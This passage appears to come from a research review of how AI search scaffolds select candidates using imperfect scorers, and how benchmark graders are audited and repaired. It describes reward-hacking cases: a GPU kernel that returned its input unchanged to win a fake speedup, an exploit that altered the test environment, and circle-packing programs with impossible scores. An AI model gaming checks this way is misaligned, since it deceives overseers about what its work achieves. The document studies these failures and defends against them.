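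But false alarms are often not random. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for mathematics benchmarks often accept only some of the valid answers. They are more likely to reject an unfamiliar solution than a conventional one, and the best candidates in a pool are unusual by definition. Suppose a screen rejects every candidate more than two standard deviations above the mean because it looks too good to be true. This removes only 2.3% of candidates, but the average value of the winner falls from 1.77 to 1.47. Removing 2.3% at random would lower it by about 0.01.

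The overall rate of false alarms is a poor measure of how much a screen harms the search. The rate among the highest-scoring good candidates matters much more, but it is harder to measure because those candidates are rare. The harm is greatest when people use search to find something new. A screen for suspicious cleverness might block a few exploits in a bug-fixing scaffold and do little harm there, but the same screen could reject the construction a mathematician hoped to find.

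### A limit that more attempts cannot remove

A scaffold can keep drawing candidates until one passes the check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that a larger budget cannot make this procedure arbitrarily reliable. If a is the share of candidates that are correct, m the miss rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

share of accepted results that are correct = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m)

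The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the probability that what passes is correct. This limit disappears only if the check never misses an error, as when a program verifies a formal proof.

The limit depends heavily on how hard the task is. In the example with 10% bad candidates, 98.8% of accepted results are correct. With the same check on a harder task, where 90% of candidates are bad, only 51% of accepted results are correct.

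Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports the same correlation between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on extended versions of both collections and on a third set, CodeContests.

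Most of these wrong programs were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to cheat. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a function that also turned every decimal into a whole number. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed. A mistake can pass because of a gap in the tests just as an exploit can, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct result a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, and looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so a user would do better not to run the search at all. These limits don't include the cost of computing, which would lower them further.

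A tenth attempt is riskier than the first, even though every attempt is an independent draw, because tasks differ in difficulty and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of its programs are correct, and on hard tasks 13% are. The check passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. A third attempt then has a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the scaffold should therefore stop after two attempts. With no limit on attempts, 72% of the final results are correct, compared with 56% of single attempts without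 any check.

A final reviewer can use the same reasoning. If a scaffold found a passing patch only on its fortieth attempt, the task is probably hard, and the patch deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first attempt. The scaffold can log the number of attempts for the reviewer with almost no overhead.

The experiments used human-written tests and models that are now old. Stroebl and colleagues expect model-written tests to add false alarms, which the human-written tests did not have. They also found that most of the gap between weak and strong models came from the tasks with poor tests. So although the formula applies to any model, the size of the effect depends on the tests, and better tests would raise the limit.

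### Fixing the acceptable set in advance

Economists have studied a related problem called delegation. A regulator reviewing a merger, for example, sees the plan that the companies propose but not the alternatives they dropped. The companies want a plan that is good for them, and the regulator can only accept or refuse it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much the regulator loses compared with searching through the same alternatives herself.

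In the main model, an agent draws n candidates independently from a known distribution. Each candidate has a nonnegative value x for the principal, who is the regulator in the example, and a nonnegative value y for the agent. Before the search begins, the principal announces which candidates she will accept. The agent then proposes one candidate, and the principal sees its x. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

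The result is that she can always choose a threshold θ such that accepting only candidates above it (or, if ties matter, at or above it) gives her

expected value ≥ ½ × expected value of the best of the n candidates

This holds however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. She needs to know n and how x is distributed, but nothing about y.

For the proof, let θ be the median of the best candidate's value, so that, ignoring ties, the best of n exceeds θ half the time. Let g be the sum of all n candidates' expected excesses over θ, where a candidate that falls short has an excess of zero. The best candidate's value is at most θ plus the total excess of all the candidates, so its expected value is at most θ + g.

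The principal receives at least θ whenever any candidate clears the threshold, which contributes θ/2 to her expected value. She also receives a candidate's excess over θ whenever it is the only one to clear the threshold, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. The other candidates all fall short with probability at least one half, independently of this one, so the excesses contribute at least g/2. Her total is therefore at least (θ + g)/2, half the best candidate's value.

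Kleinberg and Kleinberg found the result through prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must permanently accept or reject each one. If the candidates are lined up in order of the agent's preference, his favourite acceptable candidate is the first to clear the threshold. The principal's threshold therefore plays the same role as the gambler's, and known guarantees for gamblers apply to her too. If x and y are independent and have no ties, a different threshold guarantees her 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best candidate's value. If she can also see y, she can require a higher x from candidates the agent strongly prefers, which raises her share to almost 75% when n is large.

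The general factor of one half cannot be improved. Suppose that one pool in 100 contains a candidate worth 100, that every other candidate is worth 1, and that the agent dislikes the valuable one. The principal would get 1.99 on average if she searched for herself. If she accepts everything, the agent proposes an ordinary candidate and she gets 1. If she accepts only the valuable candidate, she gets 100 once in 100 runs, which also averages 1.

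In most cases, the principal does better than the worst case. If there are 16 candidates with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.94 on average. A principal who accepts anything above 0.84 gets at least 0.79 on average, even if the agent always proposes the worst acceptable candidate.

A search scaffold fits this model, with the score as y and the true value as x. Although the principal sees only the final proposal, the agent knows which candidates are acceptable and proposes his favourite among them, so the outcome is the same as screening the candidates first or checking down the list until one passes. A scorer does not adapt to the reviewer's standards, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the reviewer looks only at the top candidate and stops after a veto. To get the guarantee, engineers have to build the acceptance rule into the scaffold.

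A scorer's lack of strategy also helps the reviewer. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a more elaborate exchange, such as asking for ten proposals and choosing among them, never gives the principal more than a well-chosen acceptable set does. An agent who foresees the principal's choice would include only proposals that lead to the outcome he wants. A scaffold does not anticipate the choice and returns the ten candidates with the highest scores, so a reviewer who reads them learns something that a strategic agent would have hidden.

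The threshold has to suit the size of the search. In the example with evenly spread values, a principal who used the median threshold for 1,000 candidates when the agent drew only 16 would reject everything in about 99 runs out of 100. Engineers who control a scaffold know how many candidates it draws, which is an advantage over a regulator who has to guess how hard a company has searched.

The guarantee also assumes that the principal measures x without error. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) points out that the costly-search version of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model assumes that the agent truthfully reports a proposal's value. That paper instead studies an agent who may misreport and a principal who pays for inspections. If the check misses some exploits, the threshold rule has the same weakness as any screen, because the missed exploits return to the top of the ranking.

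Some scaffolds return a set of candidates, such as several patches that must not conflict. Under this type of constraint, every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) describes an earlier result showing that the principal can still secure a constant share of the best outcome under such constraints, though the proven share was only about 11%. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), the exact correspondence with prophet inequalities holds only for matroids, a class of constraints that includes a simple limit on the number of items.

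### When each candidate must be judged before the next appears

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent has to propose or discard each candidate before seeing the next. Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *Delegated Online Search*, prove that in the worst case the principal can then secure only a share of the order of 1/n. She can always get 1/n by accepting candidates only from the round with the highest expected value for her, because the agent then has no reason to wait.

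The agent holds out for a candidate he likes more. In the worst case that Braun and colleagues construct, one candidate in n is useful to the principal, and all useful candidates are worth the same to her, but their values to the agent differ by enormous factors. As long as a later round might bring an acceptable candidate that he values far more, he passes over the current one, and the search often ends with nothing. The principal can make him propose earlier only by refusing candidates in later rounds, and she then loses useful candidates too.

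A smaller example from the same paper has two rounds. The first-round candidate is worth 8 to the principal with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, and is always worth 3 to the agent. The second-round candidate is always worth 4 to the principal, and is worth 16 to the agent with probability ¼ and 2 otherwise. The principal would get 5 on average if she searched herself. If she accepts the candidate worth 16 to the agent, he skips the first round to wait for it, and she gets at most 4. She does better, getting 4.25 on average, if she refuses that candidate even though it is worth 4 to her, and accepts only the 8 in the first round and the candidate worth 2 to the agent in the second.

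Letting the agent look k rounds ahead, or make k proposals, raises the achievable share to the order of k/n. The loss is also smaller when the agent's values vary less, or when they stay within a limited factor of the principal's. Braun and colleagues' worst case requires values that differ by factors of the order of n^n, so it shows what can go wrong but is a poor forecast of an ordinary run.

The contrast is a reason for search scaffolds to keep their candidates. If a scaffold stores its whole pool and applies the acceptance rule after seeing everything, the guarantee of one half holds. A web agent that must buy or leave each item before seeing the next offer is in a weaker position. The strategic waiting arises only if the proposer anticipates the rule, which a fixed scorer does not do but a planning agent might.

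### Gates that no score can override

A screen can also be a set of hard requirements. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose a pretrained model for a particular robot or vehicle. Its procedure, TRIAGE, first excludes models that need sensors the vehicle lacks or that take too long to produce a plan, then ranks the rest by benchmark score. The candidates are finished models instead of patches, but the selection has the same form.

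They give a condition under which these gates make the choice safer. Let R_gate be the lowest risk of any model that fails a gate, R_best the risk of the best model that passes, and ε the most that a ranking mistake among the passing models can add. If the top scorer fails a gate and

R_gate > R_best + ε

then the model chosen after gating is less risky than the top scorer. The chosen model's risk is at most R_best + ε, and the top scorer's is at least R_gate. If every model passes, the gates change nothing.

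The inequality is simple, but it is hard to know whether it holds. In simulation, a leading driving model collided on 80 to 90% of routes when its plans arrived after the deadline. Ranking mistakes among driving models lowered scores by 0.18 to 0.48 points on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100. Huang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these two quantities have different units, so a user has to judge how they compare.

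Their comparison is also with a user who takes the top-scoring model without checking it. By the equivalence, a user who tested models from the top of the ranking down until one passed would end up with the same model as gating first, as long as the gates' results are fixed. Gating first is attractive here because some checks are quick. Reading which sensors a model needs takes a few minutes, and a model that fails this check needs no further work.

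In two of the four deployment profiles in the driving data, the model with the highest benchmark score was too slow to meet the requirements. In one of these, it scored 3.45 points more than the best model that met them, so a user comparing only scores would not have known it was unsuitable. In the profile for a single camera and real-time control, no model met the requirements, and TRIAGE returned an empty set with the reasons.

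Huang, Wan and colleagues also tested models on a full-size vehicle, with a safety driver, on a 143-metre route with one turn. The gate required a plan within 1.2 seconds of the camera image. The two highest-scoring models, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, failed the gate, and neither completed any of its five trips. The model that TRIAGE selected, DriveVLA-W0, completed four of five. Two other models that passed the gate completed all five. One of them, LTF, scored about six points lower than DriveVLA-W0 on the benchmark.

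With five trips per model, these results support the gate but don't establish its threshold. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which cannot explain five failed trips. When the researchers delayed LTF's plans by an extra second, putting it well past the deadline, it still completed all three trips, although its steering became jerky. With two extra seconds, it left its lane both times. So on this route, at this low speed, the gate would have rejected a usable configuration, contrary to the assumption that every model failing it is dangerous.

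The final review in TRIAGE is a driving test before release. The researchers trained LTF further on local recordings, and its average error on a held-out trip fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. None of their offline monitors raised an alarm. In the driving test, the retrained model drifted out of its lane on both trips, on a route that the original had completed every time, so it was not released.

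## Experiments that audit or repair the scoring function

### Testing scorers on known answers

The calculations so far took miss rates and exploit rates as given. The most direct way to measure them for a real scorer is to run it on candidates whose correctness is already known. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this for the official scorers of six benchmarks for AI agents. Where a task came with a reference solution, either a patch or a list of actions, they derived test candidates from it. The scorer should pass the reference itself and any equivalent, such as the reference with an extra read-only query. It should fail an empty attempt and any near-miss, such as the reference with one step left out.

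Agents' Last Exam, one of the six, has a separate scoring program for each task. The researchers had a language model look for flaws in the scorers of 82 public tasks, about 43,000 lines of code in total, and it reported 723. A second model tried to refute each report and rejected all but 158. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of these through the real scorers, which confirmed 36 flaws and refuted two. One counterexample failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment.

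The 36 confirmed flaws affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Including flaws that survived refutation but had no successful test would raise the figure to 62. Since 36 of the 38 counterexamples with a clear outcome worked, the true number of affected tasks is probably well above 27.

Most of the 158 flaws (91) make the scorer too lenient, and 29 make it too strict. One scorer checks a data pipeline by comparing five totals, and gives full marks to one that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another checks a survival analysis by searching the script for five text patterns. A line of code that never runs can satisfy this check, and the script can pass with random numbers as survival times. One scorer that is too strict gives zero to answers that use a job scheduler's standard syntax.

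| Benchmark | Scorer | Tasks audited | Flaws confirmed by running candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | One program per task | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong candidate or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | Comparison of databases and expected actions | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss; on 24 others an empty attempt passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written checks | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to an incomplete reference patch |
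| MCP-Atlas | One model as judge | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final state | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Tests on the final state | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

DeepSWE's checks were the strongest that the researchers examined, but a third of its tasks still accepted a patch with a block of changes missing. The judge in MCP-Atlas is told to accept numbers within 5% of the right value, but it rejected values 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values 6% off on 40. The low counts for the last two benchmarks are less informative because only 33 and 39 of their tasks ran well enough to test.

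All these candidates are either small variations on a reference solution or counterexamples that a model wrote after reading the scorer. A search may produce other kinds of candidates, so a scorer that passes such an audit can still be exploitable.

If a scorer is beyond repair or a task has none, an auditor can have a model write a new one, as the Veritas system does. The model sees the task and the starting files, but no reference solution and, on tasks like these, no candidates. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Veritas's scorers rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of the incomplete or corrupted outputs that the official tests reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

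False alarms like these may affect every good candidate for a task. In one airline task, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a scorer without Veritas's aids. The scorer required the booking to include no free bags, but the customer's silver membership entitled her to one free bag. The scorer therefore rejected the correct booking, and would have done so in a pool of any size.

Adding checks can make a scorer worse. Veritas gives the model a library of domain rules and nine principles for writing checks, such as keeping each check as loose as possible. When the researchers removed the principles and kept the rules, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates. On τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same model without any of Veritas's aids reached 0.56. Zhang, Bai and colleagues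 leave testing the new scorers inside a search to future work.

### How an accuracy figure can favour the worse checker

Auditors often sum up a checker in one number. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a natural choice of number can rank checkers in the wrong order when success has several parts. Suppose a patch succeeds only if it keeps the user's data intact and fixes the bug. An auditor wants to know how well a checker detects damage to data, but has labels only for overall success, so she measures how well the checker separates successful patches from failed ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random successful patch gets a higher score than a random failed one, with ties counting half.

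Some failed patches damage data, and others are safe but leave the bug in place. If q is the share of failed patches that are safe, then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own is the probability that a successful patch outscores one that damages data, which is the distinction the checker is meant to make. A_cross is the probability that a successful patch outscores a safe one that doesn't fix the bug, a distinction unrelated to data safety.

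In an invented example, checker 1 detects damage perfectly and gives all safe patches the same score, so its A_own is 1 and its A_cross is 0.5. Checker 2 misses some damage but happens to favour tidy patches, which fix the bug more often. Its A_own is 0.8 and its A_cross is 0.7. If 20% of the failed patches are safe, checker 1 has an AUC of 0.90 and checker 2 has 0.78. Then the model improves and rarely damages data any more, so that 90% of the failed patches are safe. Checker 1 now has an AUC of 0.55 and checker 2 has 0.71. Neither checker has changed, but the audit now prefers the one that is worse at its job. The order reverses when q exceeds

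q* = (lead of checker 1 in A_own) / (lead of checker 1 in A_own + lead of checker 2 in A_cross)

which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5.

Cieślak and Łubiński prove that when q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, knowing q and the AUC alone does not narrow down A_own at all. For example, if an auditor knew only that q was 0.9 and the AUC was 0.55, A_own could still be anything from 0 to 1.

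The reversal also appeared in experiments. In a test domain named engine, the checker judges whether a candidate is feasible and can be compared with an exact check. Training raised the model's success rate per attempt from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the checker's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The checker still scored 0.94 or more at recognising infeasible candidates in direct tests on similar pools. With 97% of failures feasible, the exact check had an AUC of 0.515, slightly below the 0.532 of an imperfect learned checker.

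The difference was larger in a collection of texts with emotion labels. A checker trained to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 on annoyance but 0.44 in the audit. A checker that mixed annoyance with gratitude had an AUC of 0.57 on annoyance and 0.68 in the audit. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions afterwards to demonstrate the effect, so the example shows how large a reversal can be but not how often one occurs. On school mathematics problems, the formula predicted no reversal, and none appeared.

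Acting on the misleading figure can damage a working checker. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, researchers retrained a checker on fresh outputs labelled by overall success. The checker became worse at detecting the kind of failure it was meant to catch in outputs from other sources, and the outputs chosen by best-of-16 selection then violated more constraints. Keeping examples of that kind of failure in the training data prevented the damage.

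These experiments changed the pool by training the model. An evolutionary search plausibly shifts the pool in the same way, because its parents already meet the easier requirements. An auditor can guard against this by saving early candidates that fail each requirement and testing each check on them.

### Hiding part of the evaluation

Hidden tests defeat memorised answers, and they also measure how far the visible score has drifted from the true objective. Zhao and colleagues, whose agents produced the lookup-table compiler, gave each of 30 programming tasks two test suites. The visible tests try each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once. The gap between the two pass rates measures the drift.

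The researchers combined several coding agents with three search methods. AIDE builds a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. Linear and Autoresearch both refine a single program repeatedly, but Linear returns the last version, while Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points with all three methods. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. No search method was consistently safer, so changing the method is a poor substitute for repairing the scorer.

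The worst gap grew with program size, from 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. Length alone predicted the gap only loosely, because some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways.

One repair is to expand the visible suite with tests that combine features. With these tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and do little when the combined features are too hard for it. The gap includes both cases, and deliberate exploits made up only a small part of it.

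Hidden tests can also reveal a kind of requirement that nobody thought to test. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes all 900-plus programs in a well-known compiler test suite. In SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the additional failures came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The suite used in development contained only valid programs. An auditor could have found this gap before any code existed by listing the kinds of input missing from the suite.

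*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built hidden tests into the scorer. It repaired a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem, and the scorer kept the fastest correct one (best-of-5). The original tests used only inputs between 0 and 1. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same dimensions as the test data. That is the right answer for positive numbers, so the scorer credited the kernel with a 374-fold speedup.

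The repaired scorer also runs each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejects the kernel if any result is wrong. The inputs multiplied by −1 caught most of the failures. Tests with inputs of other dimensions would have missed the ReLU exploit, because the kernel does the proper calculation for those. Choosing good hidden tests therefore requires some idea of what an exploit would rely on.

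The researchers also corrected the reference speed. The benchmark compared each kernel with PyTorch, a standard library, but had left off a faster hardware mode that users can enable with a single setting. With this correction and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the fall came from correcting the reference. On problems with several chained operations, that change alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden tests accounted for a fall from 1.37 to 1.17. Screening candidates would not have revealed the slow reference, the scorer's biggest flaw, because a kernel can benefit from it without containing anything wrong.

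After both repairs, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two models read the code of every kernel and agreed on flagging six, and a manual review found that four of these were exploits. When the researchers withheld the test inputs from the prompt and generated those kernels again, the exploits disappeared. Four is a minimum, because the count excludes any exploit that either model missed.

In machine-learning competitions, designers also have to decide how much a search may learn from hidden data. An agent usually sets aside part of its training data and reports its own validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its true test score, rather than by this validation score, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real scaffold has access to the test score, so this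 is an upper limit on what a better final choice could gain from the same candidates.

AIRA2, an evolutionary search scaffold, splits the labelled data once. The agent trains on 80%, the search scores candidates on another 10%, and the scaffold chooses the final submission on the last 10%. A separate container computes the scores, and the agent sees a score but never the labels. On 30 competitions, this setup raised the average leaderboard position by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours, compared with letting agents report their own scores. (The paper's results table implies gains of 15.0 and 19.7.) When agents reported their own scores, searching for 72 hours instead of 24 brought no improvement.

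Surprisingly, choosing the submission on the untouched final 10% of the data gave nearly the same results as choosing it on the data that had guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier systems came from noise in the evaluation, and that the agents had not memorised their data. When every candidate picks its own validation data, some get an easy sample. Among 100 equally good candidates whose scores have a random error of one point, the winner looks 2.5 points better than it is. When all candidates are scored on the same data, much of the luck is shared and does not affect their ranking.

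The experiment removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could appear with more computing power.

AIRA2's result is compatible with the large gaps in SpecBench because the two hide different kinds of data. AIRA2 hides a random sample of the available examples, which is enough to expose a candidate that has only memorised the rest. SpecBench hides tests that combine features in ways the visible tests do not. For example, if a compiler's test suite contains only valid programs, hiding a random third of it would never reveal that the compiler accepts invalid ones.

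### Keeping the search away from the scorer

Hidden tests offer no protection if a candidate can alter the code that runs them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount how an exploit scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because it could change the environment in which the tests ran. AIRA2 avoids this by scoring candidates in a separate container from the one where the agent works.

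The separation is harder to keep when a search evolves the agent's own software. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a model rewrite almost everything around a coding agent, including its prompts, tools, control logic and verification steps, and freezes only a small interface that the evaluation needs. The evolved agents have to write code that passes unit tests and withstands attacks that stay hidden while they work on a task. The scaffold picks the winning agent on one set of tasks, and the winner is then evaluated on tasks that played no part in the selection.

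A search that rewards only working code may loosen an agent's verification steps, because looser checks let more code through. Yu and colleagues therefore score security separately and finally select the agent whose lower score is highest. Suppose one agent's code works on 80% of tasks and is secure on 40%, while another's works on 58% and is secure on 58%. An average would favour the first agent, 60% to 58%, but this rule selects the second. At most 40% of the first agent's programs can be both working and secure, while the second could reach 58%. The second agent could still do worse, because the tasks where its code works may not be the ones where it is secure. In the worst case, only 16% of its programs meet both requirements, compared with 20% for the first agent.

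Evolving for working code alone brought only marginal gains in security. The full method beat earlier ones by more than 10% on two benchmarks, but Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to several changes combined. They also found that better agents often improved in both functionality and security. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the separate security score helps by itself.

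### Cautious scores, and safety as a term or a gate

Since some flaws will survive any audit, a scaffold can also use a pessimistic score, which subtracts a penalty where the scorer's estimate is uncertain. A candidate with a score of 9 and a penalty of 4 then loses to one with a score of 8 and a penalty of 1. The score that kept best-of-N improving on school mathematics in *From Curiosity to Caution* was pessimistic in this way. The penalty helps only where the scorer's uncertainty signals a possible error, so a candidate that is overrated with high confidence keeps its high score.

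*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested other cautious rules on a simulated robot arm. A fixed model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the outcome of each, and the scorer averages a safety score and a task-progress score. The robot follows the selected sequence for five control steps, then the search repeats. The researchers gave the scorer's simulator one of three faults: it misplaced objects by roughly 10 cm, made the arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly. The robot itself moved in an accurate simulation.

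Increasing the pool from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes with a safely completed task from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, across 60 task settings and all three faults. With an accurate scorer, the same increase brought safe completion to 49.8% and violations to 4.5%. The gain in safe completion with the flawed scorers was therefore about half of that with an accurate scorer, but the reduction in violations was only a fifth. Larger pools did harm in some settings. On the hardest tasks involving contact with people, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues singled out this group because it shows the effect clearly.

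Soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores, helped modestly. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion by about four percentage points for each of the two faults in the arm's response, and by about one point for misplaced objects. The best setting differed for each fault and was chosen on the same episodes used to report these gains, so a user who had to choose a setting in advance would probably gain less.

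They also fitted new weights for safety and progress to each fault. On the tasks involving people, safe completion with 75 candidates reached 86%, compared with 68% for soft selection with the original weights. But across the 57 settings not used for fitting, the new weights changed little when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and made both safety and completion worse when it responded too weakly.

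A weighted sum also lets progress compensate for danger. With equal weights, an action with a safety score of −0.2 and a progress score of 0.5 gets 0.15, while a perfectly safe action with a progress score of 0.2 gets only 0.10. The scaffold then chooses an action that its own simulator predicts to be unsafe. A safety gate prevents this by removing every action with a predicted violation and ranking the rest by progress. The gate is in effect a candidate screen that uses the scorer's predictions.

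Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions with such a gate, using the simulator that misplaced objects. The gate never chose an action with a predicted violation, but it did choose unsafe actions whose violations the simulator had missed. These rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Switching from a weighted sum to a gate cannot remove such choices. If the weighted sum selects an action that looks safe, that action has the highest progress score among those that look safe, so the gate selects it too.

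Safety therefore worked better as a gate only when the scorer could predict the violation. The gate also leaves the robot without an action when every candidate looks unsafe. Because the replay used saved decisions, it did not measure how many tasks a robot with a gate would complete. A gate is more useful when it relies on information that the score lacks, such as the response times in TRIAGE, which the benchmark score did not include.

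### What an audit costs

Expert time is the most visible requirement of these audits. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and discarded 68.3% of them. Five hundred of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Models can now do much of the reading, but people still have to settle the doubtful cases. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, official tests accepted 57 altered outputs that differed in effect from the reference, and researchers judged each one by hand. Most were acceptable, but 15 were defective.

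An audit examines one scorer, no matter how many candidates the search later produces. Veritas used about 1.7 million input tokens per task to write scorers for τ²-bench, and that figure doesn't depend on how many candidates the scorers then judge.

Hidden tests use up data and effort that could have helped the search. AIRA2 sets aside 20% of its labelled examples. SpecBench needed an average of 93 held-out tests per task on top of 59 visible ones, and a reference program that passes them all. Hidden tests also become less useful once the model sees their results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its kernel to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An evolutionary search that returned these results every round would gradually begin optimizing for the hidden tests too.

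More thorough scoring also takes longer, though careful design can limit the delay. For example, the repaired kernel benchmark checks correctness on four sets of inputs but measures speed on only one. If a full evaluation requires hours of training, as in many machine-learning competitions, making it longer leaves time to test fewer candidates.

Flaws that appear only after a long search are the hardest to plan for. In earlier experiments on speeding up GPU kernels, Zhao and colleagues compared each kernel's speed in isolation with its effect on the training of a whole model. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one was 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100, so auditing only the first 10 steps would have revealed less than half of the later gap.

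Asking the model to look for signs of reward hacking in its own search was not a reliable alternative to repairing the scorer. When the model did this review after each new best score, the share of results that improved only on the visible measure fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for kernels, but it rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

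## Experiments that screen candidates before ranking

### A second agent that inspects every program

A scaffold can also use a separate checker to look for reward hacks. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built such a checker into Vesper, an evolutionary scaffold. They tested Vesper on one task, placing 26 circles without overlaps in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358.

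In each round, a coding agent edits a copy of a parent program and tests it, and the scorer adds up the radii. A second agent then reads the program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps every program that the second agent flags out of the pool of parents. The checker always ran on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, which costs about a ninth as much per token as gpt-5.2-codex, the stronger of the two models that wrote programs. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

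Each run had 40 million tokens to cover both writing and checking. In half of the conditions, the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs, and the table gives their average number of programs and the better of their final scores.

| Model writing the programs | History database | Screen | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
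| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

The exploits were easy to recognise. Without the screen, the stronger model's highest raw scores exceeded 10^10. Circles that don't overlap in a unit square have a total area of at most 1, so the sum of 26 radii can be at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 when they reported the unscreened runs.

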